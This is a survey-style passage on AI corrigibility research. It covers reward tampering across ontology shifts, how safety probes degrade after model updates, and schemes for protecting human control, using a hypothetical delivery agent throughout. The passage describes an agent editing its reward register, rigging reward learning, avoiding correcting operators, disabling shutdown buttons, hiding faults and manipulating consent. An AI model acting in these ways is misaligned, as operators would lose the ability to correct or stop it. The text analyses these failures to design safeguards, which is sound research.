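De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best maps from ten runs of a simple search gave this translation:

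| New square | Old square | Utility if the goal is the right-hand end | Utility if the goal had been the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. But if its goal had been the second square, the new middle square would be worth about half as much as the goal, although nobody decided it should be worth anything.

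The procedure can also give an arbitrary answer without indicating any uncertainty, because by design it ignores the names of states and compares only how they behave. Suppose the delivery agent's old model has three states: memory normal, register altered and log file altered. A "write" command alters either the register or the log file, with equal probability, and further writes do nothing. A "reset" command restores normal memory. The agent's sensor shows only whether something has changed. The new model has states a, b and c that behave identically to these, with a as the normal state.

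| Meaning of b | Meaning of c | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Register altered | Log file altered | 0 |
| Log file altered | Register altered | 0 |
| Either, with equal probability | Either, with equal probability | 2.77 |

Both definite translations are perfect, so the one the search settles on depends on where it starts. If the protection follows the translation, it is as likely to end up on the log file as on the register. A sensor that could tell the two apart would break the tie.

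De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models.

### Which new variables inherit the protection

Designers can carry a goal over to a new world model by assigning a utility to each new state, but they must also decide which new variables to hold at a baseline if they want to carry over indifference.

Suppose the register turns out to hold one number for ordinary parcels and one for express parcels, both 5. The old model had no state in which the two differ. If the agent writes 9 for express parcels and 1 for ordinary ones, a translation might treat the result as half "register at 9" and half "register at 1". The average is 5, as if nobody had touched the register. If the designers hold only this average fixed, the agent can still gain by changing the difference. Suppose it can deliver ten express parcels a day, and editing the numbers takes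 as long as delivering one:

| Plan | Score with both numbers held at 5 | Score with only their average held at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver ten express parcels | 50 | 50 |
| Write 9 for express and 1 for ordinary, then deliver nine express parcels | 45 | 81 |

Here both numbers should inherit the protection, but in other cases only one should. The agent might discover that the number in the register is the sum of a rate set by the operators and a bonus that rises automatically when parcels arrive on time. The company probably wants the agent to earn the bonus by being punctual, so only the rate should be protected. Both cases look the same in the model, where one variable has split into two. Designers can tell them apart only by remembering why they protected the register.

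### Diamonds made of atoms

In the best-known example, from Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer* (2015), the task is to build an AI that makes as much diamond as possible, given unlimited computing power. The goal seems easy to define, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

A related article, *ontology identification*, imagines programmers who know about atoms but not nuclear physics. In their AI's world model, a carbon atom is a basic object of type 6, and the utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to four others of the same type. The AI then discovers protons and neutrons, and its new model contains no type-6 objects. Common sense suggests that the utility function should now count nuclei with six protons. The article calls this adjustment "utility rebinding" and says nobody has proposed a formula for it.

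Rebinding also requires deciding cases that the old model could not distinguish. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the old definition doesn't determine whether to count it. The article compares this to the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of a person's mental abilities. Facts about chimpanzees' brains don't settle that question, so choosing a new definition is partly a choice of values.

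According to the article, a more efficient way of representing diamonds will probably cause this problem much earlier than any discovery of new physics would.

### When a concept splinters

In *Generalised models*, a series of forum posts, Armstrong calls the problem "model splintering". It happens when an idea that works in one imperfect model becomes ambiguous or stops working in the next. For example, if Homer had programmed an AI to increase people's honour, the AI would now have to choose between reputation, integrity, chastity and revenge, among other meanings.

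In Armstrong's formal version, q translates each situation e in the new model into the old one. A new reward function R* is an acceptable successor to the old one, R, if

$$R^{*}(e) = R(q(e))$$

for every new situation that has an old counterpart. Suppose a sorting robot earns reward for red objects, and every red object in its training is a cube. When it learns to see shape as well as colour, "count red objects" and "count cubes" are both acceptable successors. So is any weighted mixture whose weights add up to 1. As long as red objects and cubes coincide, the successors agree and the extra feature does no harm. The reward splinters when the robot meets a red egg, because natural successors now disagree. Armstrong admits that terms such as "natural" are still informal.

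The order in which the robot learns things can hide the ambiguity. If it encounters the red egg before it can see shape, it will count the egg as red. When it later learns about shape, "count red objects" will seem the only natural successor, although "count cubes" fits the original training equally well. Armstrong therefore recommends comparing each new model with the original training situations rather than with the previous translation. For the delivery agent, that means going back to the company's original examples of tampering after each shift.

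### Keeping the old model, protecting every candidate, or asking

Designers could keep the old model just for judging whether a plan tampers with the protected variable. This preserves the variable's original meaning, but the agent then judges tampering by a model it knows to be wrong. In *ontology identification*, an AI that can consider only universes built from classical atoms sees evidence of quantum physics. It concludes that a giant computer built from such atoms is simulating quantum physics for it, and it tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer. The delivery agent would make a simpler mistake. In its old model, reward comes from the old machine, so rewriting the numbers on the new servers would not count as tampering.

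A similar approach is to define the protected variable by the agent's inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc considers this for utility functions and rejects it because inputs are only proxies for what people care about, and the agent may manipulate them.

Protecting every candidate successor avoids having to guess which one is right, but the agent becomes less useful each time a candidate turns out to be something it needs to influence, such as the punctuality bonus or the number of parcels delivered. The list can also grow quickly. If every protected variable splits into three at each shift, one variable becomes 81 after four shifts. Armstrong suggests that an AI should be more cautious the more its reward splinters, which would limit this loss of usefulness to times when the ambiguity is serious.

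The agent could also stop and ask when the candidates disagree. It can carry on if the same plan, such as delivering parcels, is best whichever variable inherits the protection. But asking only works if the agent notices the disagreement and the operators understand variables they didn't design. The operators may also have no settled answer, as with honour. *Ontology identification* adds that the agent could lose track of whom to ask. If its instructions define programmers as things made of carbon atoms, it may find none once it models the universe as quantum fields.

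The same article expresses the hope that world models will be written in a form that people can search. Designers could then search for the protected variable by its causes and effects, and repeat the search after every shift. For the delivery company, they might search for "the number that the program multiplies by the scan count", which would also find the right number on the new servers. Neural networks aren't written in such a form, so for now designers have to find variables with probes.

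### Whether probes survive further training

Companies train a language model to predict text, producing a base model, and then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared directions in the models' activations before and after this further training. The direction that separates true statements from false ones stayed almost the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the base model identified true statements in the later versions about as accurately as a probe trained on those versions, with differences of less than four percentage points.

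The direction that controls refusals changed much more. Adding the final model's own refusal direction to its activations made it refuse every harmless request, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8% of them.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes for four safety-related properties on two models. Duan scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop. Storing a model's weights at lower precision caused big drops in at most 3.3% of cases, while fine-tuning caused them in 43% to 54%. Probes for private information were the most fragile, with big drops in 57% of cases, and probes for whether a request deserves a refusal were the least fragile, with big drops in 8%.

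Retraining a probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so most of the information was still in the updated model. Duan also repaired the old probes without new labels by fitting a map from the updated model's activations to the original model's. This worked in all 111 cases that needed a repair.

A probe can still work after the direction it reads has changed a lot. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found that further training rotated the direction separating unsafe from safe requests by 17° to 35°, yet the old probe's AUC on one set of prompts changed by no more than 0.027. On another set, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful, so the probes that survived further training were partly detecting alarming language.

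AUC can hide another failure, because it measures only how a probe ranks examples. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then applied them to updated models. In the worst case, the flag rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although no probe's AUC changed by more than 0.0058. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts corrected the rate. Similarly, if the scale of a protected variable shifts, the agent may hold the variable at a baseline number that now means something else.

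To hold a variable fixed inside a network, designers would have to be able to change it as well as read it, and a direction that works well for reading it may not work well for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that in all three models they tested, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was not the one that best changed it.

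A variable can also stay the same while the rest of the network starts to use it differently. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six pairs of base and further-trained models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes of the models' representations could tell the texts apart, but the models could not do so in their answers, and further training made the answers worse on average. With negated statements such as "Paris is not in Spain", further training taught several models to use information about truth that they already had. In both cases, the main change was in how the models turned their representations into answers. For a protected variable, this would be a change in the arrows that lead out of it.

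### Whether probes work on unfamiliar inputs

A probe can also fail on new inputs when the model hasn't changed. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that probes for deception score above 0.96 on clean tests but become unreliable when the inputs change. Training the probes on a wider range of writing styles raised their average score on unseen styles to about 0.98. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that probes for true medical statements mostly still worked when the language changed between formal and informal, but failed on negated statements and on questions from a different exam.

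Some of these failures may come from an ambiguity in the probe's training data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained a model to report a secret 0 or 1 truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. When that probe was tested on conversations with rivals, where the two are opposites, its AUC was 0.006, meaning it ranked nearly every pair of cases the wrong way round. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

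A designer who saw only the first probe might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth. But the prompt contained the secret value, so the second probe may just have been reading a copy of it.

### Whether different models converge

Ontology shifts would be easier to handle if capable models tended to represent the world in the same way, because designers could then expect to find the protected variable in each new model. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations do converge as the models grow, even when they learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text.

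*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. Sadeghi and Becker add some practical support. They used a linear map fitted on neutral text to move probes between models from different families, and the probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance.

Part of the similarity between models may have little to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained models with random weights score 0.864 for similarity on one common measure, while trained models score 0.612. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four models grouped words on related topics together, but only one did so reliably for disguised synonyms. This suggests that the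 models share word co-occurrence statistics more than meanings.

Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, defend a narrower "Aristotelian" view. They found that model size and the number of layers compared can inflate similarity scores, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains. After correcting for this, they found that larger models no longer looked much more alike overall but still increasingly agreed on which examples are most similar to one another. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction itself can remove the overall trend, so wider convergence remains an open question.

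If only the narrower kind of convergence holds, designers could probably recognise typical cases of tampering in a new model, because those cases would still lie close together. But they would have less reason to trust a translation in unusual cases or to assume that a baseline keeps its meaning.

Even complete agreement between models wouldn't show that their variables are the right ones. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that relying on the hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlations for genuine representation. If the register always matched the operators' approval during training, two models might each learn a single variable for both. Most of the research also concerns models of text and images. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly begun to test for convergence in models that predict the results of actions,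 which are the models an agent would use to plan around a protected variable.

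## Protecting human control instead of a physical mechanism

When the delivery company moves its reward system to new servers, an agent that is indifferent to the old register has a new number to tamper with. The operators care about being able to correct the agent, wherever the number is stored. Some researchers therefore try to protect human control itself, meaning people's informed and effective ability to direct, correct or stop an agent through any mechanism.

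### Four things the company could protect

| Protected | What it covers | What it leaves open | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number in the register | Editing the number, or talking the operators into entering a higher one | Altering the reward program, repeated scans, false confirmations, a new register elsewhere | Read the memory and compare it with the operators' instructions |
| The process that computes the reward | Tampering with the number, the program or the scans, on any server | Misleading the operators | Compare the program with an approved copy and count some parcels by hand |
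| The operators' decision about the reward and about stopping the agent | Tampering with any record of the decision, and pressure on the operators to change it | Decisions that rest on false beliefs | Keep signed instructions, which record what people decided but not why |
| The operators' informed ability to change that decision | False beliefs, lost skills and dependence on the agent | Harm that well-informed operators choose or fail to prevent | Question the operators and stage faults for them to find |

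At the third level, the agent's score depends on the rate the operators have chosen, not the number stored in a machine's register, so editing the register doesn't raise the score. Each level covers more substitutes than the one before it but is harder to check. Anyone with access can read a register in seconds, but no instrument measures whether the operators understand what the agent is doing.

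A baseline doesn't suit the fourth level either. The company wants its operators to learn from the agent's reports, so it can't simply have the agent plan as if their understanding will never change.

### Learning a goal without influencing it

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) work at the level of the decision. They study an agent that learns from people what to value while already acting on what it has learned, so it can influence what it learns.

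In their main example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the first answer. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask. The delivery agent could do the same, without lying to anyone or touching the register, by raising the question of its reward only when the more generous manager is on duty.

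A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy makes no difference to the average reward function it expects to learn. This extends the condition that Armstrong's 2017 paper placed on single events. The paper also defines a stronger property. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the reward function, so that the agent's actions can only reveal those facts:

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

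Here ρ is the learning process, h is everything the agent has done and seen, μ is a possible environment, and ξ is the agent's initial beliefs about which environment it is in. The fixed rule η assigns reward functions to environments. The agent's history affects only its beliefs about μ.

A chess example shows why the stronger property matters. A coin toss decides which colour the agent plays, and the agent normally gets a reward of 1 if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets 1 if its opponent wins. Swapping leaves "white wins" and "black wins" each 50% likely to be its goal, so the process is unriggable. But the agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

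Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Conversely, every unriggable process has the same average reward functions as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that earns less reward than an alternative under every goal. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, in either career. The child still asks her, because that gives 10 − 1 = 9 points as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor, even though asking the father would earn 1 point more for a banker or a doctor.

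The researchers also trained agents on a small grid with both parents, some money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor. Each step costs 0.1. They compared an ordinary learner with a "counterfactual" one, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if the agent walked straight to her. They took her answer as the correct goal:

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its score by its own standard | Its score under the correct goal | Counterfactual agent's score |
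|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother to hear the answer it expects, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

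In the second row, the agent knows what it would hear and avoids hearing it. At the delivery company, such an agent would avoid the operators when it expected them to correct it.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Like stratified indifference, it bases the goal on what people would have chosen if the agent had behaved in some fixed way, such as staying switched off. The agent therefore gains nothing by interfering with their actual choice.

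However, the method limits what people can do. The paper says that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. The delivery company wants operators to be able to correct the agent as soon as they notice a mistake. But an agent that follows the rate they would have set in its absence treats their new instruction only as evidence about that rate. Designers also have to define words such as "asking" and "parent", which the paper leaves as a separate problem.

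### Obedient agents and vigilant operators

Carey and Everitt keep the live instruction and set conditions on both the agent and the person giving it. In their model, the agent acts, the person may request a shutdown, and the agent responds. Let H = 0 mean that the person requests a shutdown, and S = 0 that the agent and any subagents have shut down. U is the person's utility, with 0 as the neutral level. The conditions are:

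- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down whenever the person asks, so $P(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1$.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for a shutdown whenever $\mathbb{E}[U \mid o] < \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid o]$, where o is what the person can observe. In other words, they ask whenever stopping is better on average in the situations that fit their observations.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down does no harm on average, so $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$.

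Carey and Everitt prove that the person's expected utility is never negative if the person is vigilant and the agent is obedient and cautious. Whenever stopping is better than continuing, a vigilant person asks for a shutdown and an obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, which has an expected utility of 0 or more because the agent is cautious.

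Suppose the delivery agent's work is worth 5 to the company on four days out of five. On the fifth, it mixes up medicines and costs the company 30. Stopping it is worth 0.

| What the operators see | What they do | Average value per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every mix-up as it begins | Stop the agent on bad days | 4 |
| Nothing | Stop the agent every day, if they are vigilant | 0 |
| A screen that always says "normal", which they believe | Never stop the agent | −2 |

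The button works in every row. With the misleading screen, the agent is still obedient and cautious, but the operators are not vigilant, so the theorem doesn't apply.

The condition of caution is meant to stop the agent from making itself indispensable. For example, an agent whose work costs the company 8 a day could keep itself running by scrapping the old dispatching system, so that stopping the agent would cost 10.

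The paper also covers non-obstruction, the property that people would still benefit if they changed their minds. A chatbot could manipulate its user into giving the wrong instruction, work out what the user really wants, and do the opposite of what the user said. The user would get the right result but have no control. If the user later wanted only for the chatbot to obey, this policy would be worth −1, compared with 0 for a shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and keeps the person vigilant exactly when it is non-obstructive under every change of mind that preserves vigilance.

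But the definition of vigilance contains the person's true utility function. If designers could write that function down, they could build an agent to maximise it and would need a shutdown button much less. The theorem also allows some manipulation. Carey and Everitt point out that an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall result was good for them.

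The paper proves that causal indifference can satisfy the conditions, but only by assuming that an indifferent agent will leave the person vigilant. That assumption can fail, because the agent behind the misleading screen could be completely indifferent to its shutdown button.

### Ranking deference above the task

Aran Nayebi's design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* tries to get these results from an agent that doesn't know people's true utility. The requirement to leave the chance of a successful shutdown unchanged is one of five separate objectives, in order of priority:

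1. Deference gives +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access penalises any change in the predicted chance that a shutdown will work.
3. Truthfulness gives +1 if every message is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution penalises actions that are hard to reverse.
5. Task reward measures the usefulness of the agent's work.

The agent maximises a weighted sum, with the weights spaced so that the task can't outweigh deference. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and task reward lies between −1 and 1. If the agent acts without approval, it loses 14 points on deference and can gain at most 13: 8 on truthfulness, 3 on caution and 2 on the task. It can't gain on switch access, because waiting already leaves the switch alone.

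Nayebi proves that in a single round, an optimal agent of this kind waits for approval, keeps its off switch working and does not lie. The agent also benefits people on average if, as in Carey and Everitt's theorem, they are vigilant and a shutdown is harmless. Without such assumptions, whether an agent accepts correction does not determine whether it does good or harm.

A second theorem covers an agent that acts over many rounds and has learned its objectives imperfectly. It limits the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. But the proof requires every safety margin to be larger than anything the agent could gain in later rounds. Given the ranking of the weights, that is possible only if the agent values each round at less than a ninth of the one before. The limit also weakens quickly as the number of rounds grows. If each round counts for a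 tenth of the one before, the effect of learning errors is multiplied by 11,111 over five rounds. The theorem therefore offers little assurance about an agent that plans far ahead.

The truthfulness objective also doesn't ensure that the agent keeps people informed. An agent that sends no messages gets the full score because it has said nothing false. For example, the delivery agent could wait for approval to continue without reporting a medicine mix-up.

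### Rewarding an agent for people's power

Another approach makes human power the agent's goal. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure how many different goals a person could achieve, given what the person knows and how well they choose. The agent never tries to guess which goal the person actually has. A person's power in state s is

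$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

where V(s, g) is the chance that the person achieves goal g if they try. Setting ζ above 1 favours reliable choices. With ζ = 2 and two possible goals, to keep the delivery agent running or to stop it, the measure gives:

| The operators' situation | Chance of keeping it running | Chance of stopping it | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable stop button | 1 | 1 | 1 |
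| A button that works half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| No button | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Run" and "stop" buttons with no labels | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The measure depends on what operators know as well as on the machinery they have. It assigns even less power to operators who don't know which button is which than to operators with no button. It can also protect individuals, because with the recommended settings, no increase in the power of someone who already has at least two reliable options can make up for taking away another person's last choice between two options.

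Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world where a locked door kept a person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. They also predict that such an agent will ask for confirmation before it obeys. In a simple model where people give the wrong command 10% of the time, it asks for confirmation twice.

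However, the agent values the total number of goals people can reach, and being able to stop it is only one of those goals. Suppose its help makes 100 goals certain. A destroy button would add one more goal but bring a 5% risk that someone destroys the agent by mistake. The sum in the formula would fall from 100 to 100 × 0.95² + 1 = 91.25, so the agent would disable the button. Heitzig and Potham expect their agent to keep a pause button but usually disable a destroy button, and to disable even the pause button if it considers itself very empowering. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them to coordinate. Heitzig and Potham are not sure that these effects are undesirable, since the agent would cause them only when doing so increases total human power.

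The evidence consists of simple cases and one grid world, and there is no proof that people will keep control of the agent. The method also relies on an accurate model of how people think and behave. Heitzig and Potham warn that flaws in training could produce a "convenient" but wrong model, which would lead the agent to overestimate how much power people have.

### Losing control while every switch works

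Suppose the delivery agent reorganises its routes to save fuel, and as a result the switch labelled "north depot" now stops the vans in the south. Every switch still works and the agent has not lied, but an operator who needs to stop a van in the north will press the wrong switch.

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) names this kind of harm. An epistemic side effect is a change, not specified in the agent's objective, in what people know or believe. An agent can create a false belief by saying something untrue, by doing something that observers misinterpret, or by changing the world without telling anyone. It can also leave people ignorant, for example by moving things to places they don't know about.

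The researchers tested a remedy with a simulated robot that cooks a meal before a person uses the same kitchen. When the robot finishes, it gets a bonus proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[V(h, s)]$$

where V is the reward the person can expect, h is what the person has observed, and s is the true state of the kitchen. The person acts on h, but s determines what happens to them. Klassen and colleagues compared this robot with an ordinary one and with one that considers the person's reward but assumes that the person can see everything. The table gives the extra cost to the person:

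| Situation | Ordinary robot | Robot that assumes the person sees everything | Robot that allows for what the person can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person needs dishes, which the robot may have moved | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, but the person checks only one cupboard | Never finishes | 0 | 0 |
| The person needs utensils, which the robot may have moved | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The floor is wet and the robot's shortest path knocks over the warning sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
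| An open cupboard reveals food that has expired | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The wet floor example shows why it isn't enough for a robot to take the person's welfare into account. The robot in the middle column does this, but it knocks over the sign because it assumes the person can see the water. The robot in the last column takes two extra steps to go around the sign.

The expired food case is less reassuring, because the bonus rewards good results for people, which doesn't always require keeping them informed. The successful robot closes the cupboard, so the person never learns the food is there. By the same reasoning, the delivery agent might hide an accurate but alarming report if it thought the operators would overreact and shut it down.

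The method also gives the robot no reason to avoid a false belief that doesn't reduce the person's expected reward. If the operators never use the emergency switch in the robot's model, the robot incurs no penalty for confusing them about it. The researchers wrote the possible human behaviour by hand, but a real agent would have to learn it. Designers also can't simply tell the agent to keep people's beliefs the same, because unchanged beliefs become false when the world changes.

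### What developers ask of their models

AI companies already describe human control in general terms in the documents that guide their models. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic asks its general-purpose Claude models not to undermine the ability of legitimate "principals" to adjust, correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. Principals are Anthropic and the businesses and users that Claude works for, each within their role. The rule doesn't refer to a particular button or server, so it would still apply if the equipment changed.

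The constitution also covers people's beliefs. Claude should not deceive or manipulate its principals, and should influence them only by legitimate means. The constitution treats influence as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing it, or if the person would be upset to discover it. Under the constitution, people's trust in AI should also depend on whether the AI deserves it.

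Anthropic allows Claude to refuse to take part in something it finds morally abhorrent and to object openly, but Claude should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape in order to prevent a legitimate principal from stopping it. If somebody steals the model or bypasses Anthropic's official decision-making, the people giving the orders are no longer legitimate principals.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new version adds explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) describes a principle of cooperating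 when people monitor, correct or stop the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* notes that the rule on controlling side effects has moved to a level that users can explicitly override.

Microsoft's code of conduct, published in September 2026, is more direct about shutdown and tells the model to let users turn it off, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026).

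These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated guidelines. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's internal think tank, told an audience at Harvard that Claude does not follow its constitution 100% of the time.

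General wording also requires a model to recognise a means of control that it has never seen. *ShutdownMod* tests how models respond to an explicit request to shut down. A harder test would disguise the mechanism. For example, operators might pause an agent by leaving a shared calendar entry blank, and testers could ask the agent to tidy the calendar. An agent that filled in the blank would disable the pause mechanism, even if it would obey any direct order to stop.

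Recognising an unfamiliar means of control requires the kind of judgement that failed when Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The Harvard Gazette says the upload arguably violated one of the constitution's absolute rules.

### Objections to protecting control

Protecting human control leaves open which humans should have it. The delivery company's operators, managers, customers and regulators may all want to correct the agent, and they may disagree. Anthropic's constitution gives the final say to Anthropic's legitimate decision-making processes. That settles many disputes, but someone still has to judge which processes are legitimate. To judge this, the constitution suggests asking whether people gained or used power fairly, whether they are accountable to anyone, and whether they acted openly.

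An agent also has to learn what control means, and the concept it learns may again differ from the intended one. During training, operators who are in control usually also say that they are, so the agent might learn to keep them saying so rather than to keep them in control. If designers suspect a similar mistake about the register, they can look up the correct number, but they have no comparable record of whether people were really in control.

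People can also agree to give up control. Suppose the agent persuades the operators that the night shift no longer needs a stop button. They have consented, but perhaps only because the agent told them about the false alarms and left out the real faults. Making the agent indifferent to their decision would remove its motive for misleading them. But the agent might still leave out the faults for another reason, such as keeping its reports short, and the operators could still agree to remove the button.

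Indifference can conflict with human control when the operators need the agent's help. If the alarm that warns them about medicine mix-ups breaks, an indifferent agent has no reason to tell them. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent to repair broken safety measures, or at least report that they were broken.

Rewarding the agent for keeping the operators in control would give it a reason to report the alarm, but also a reason to manage the operators. It might oppose a plan to cut the night shift, or stop the operators from taking a holiday. Anthropic avoids part of this problem by treating its absolute rules as limits on what Claude does, not as goals for Claude to promote. Claude must not undermine oversight, even to prevent someone else from doing something worse.

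The delivery company could similarly require the agent to report every fault it notices in the alarm, whatever the operators then decide. But the company would have to let honest information change people's minds, and it would need a way to distinguish that information from manipulation.

### Why mechanisms still matter

A named mechanism is much easier to check and prove things about than human control. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer that stops an agent from resisting authorised changes to its goals. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large class of simulated worlds, and finds that the agent has an incentive to protect key parts of it. The proof excludes hostile worlds, which may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

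Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever undermine human control. Such a program could also decide whether any given computer program will ever finish, which is known to be impossible (the halting problem). Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, so the company can still test particular mechanisms over particular periods.

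The company can use human control as the standard for choosing its mechanisms. When it moves to new servers, it can list every way the operators currently correct the agent and protect each one. It can also periodically stage a medicine mix-up and measure how long the operators take to notice it and stop the agent. If they fail to do so even though every switch works, the company has found a problem that inspecting the register would not reveal.

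Using both kinds of protection helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the lock on the register fails in 1 case in 100, and the operators miss 1 in 10 cases of tampering. If the failures are independent, tampering succeeds unnoticed in 1 case in 1,000. But if the operators learn about the register only from the agent's reports, an agent that gets past the lock can also hide the change, and the figure may be as high as 1 in 100. The operators therefore need information that doesn't come through the agent, such as phone calls to a random sample of customers.

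## Limiting harm without a complete list of protected variables

The agent can still damage things that nobody thought to mention, however well the delivery company protects its operators' control. Several methods try to limit such damage without naming the things at risk. Some penalise large changes of any kind, some remove whole classes of influence, and some list what the agent may do instead of what it must leave alone.

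### Why omissions are costly

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often push the others to extreme values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this. In its model, people want more of every attribute of the world, but the objective they give a robot includes only some of them. The attributes share limited resources, so past a certain point the robot can raise one only by lowering another.

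Suppose the delivery company cares about only two attributes, speed (x) and road safety (y), and values them equally, so its utility is x + y. Limited working hours impose the constraint $2^x + 2^y \leq 16$. The agent's objective includes only speed.

| Speed | Safety | The company's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.9 | 0.10 | 4.00 |
| 3.99 | −3.18 | 0.81 |
| 3.999 | −6.50 | −2.50 |

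The company gains at first because some hours were unused. After that, speed can approach 4 but never reach it, and each tiny gain in speed reduces safety by more than the last.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. A second theorem gives the condition under which optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes people's utility below any given level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every level u, the possible states with a utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The theorem describes optimisation without limit, so it doesn't show how soon the losses begin.

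The agent skips vehicle checks because they take time, and it gains nothing from the lower safety itself. The harm is a side effect, so making the agent indifferent to road safety would not prevent it.

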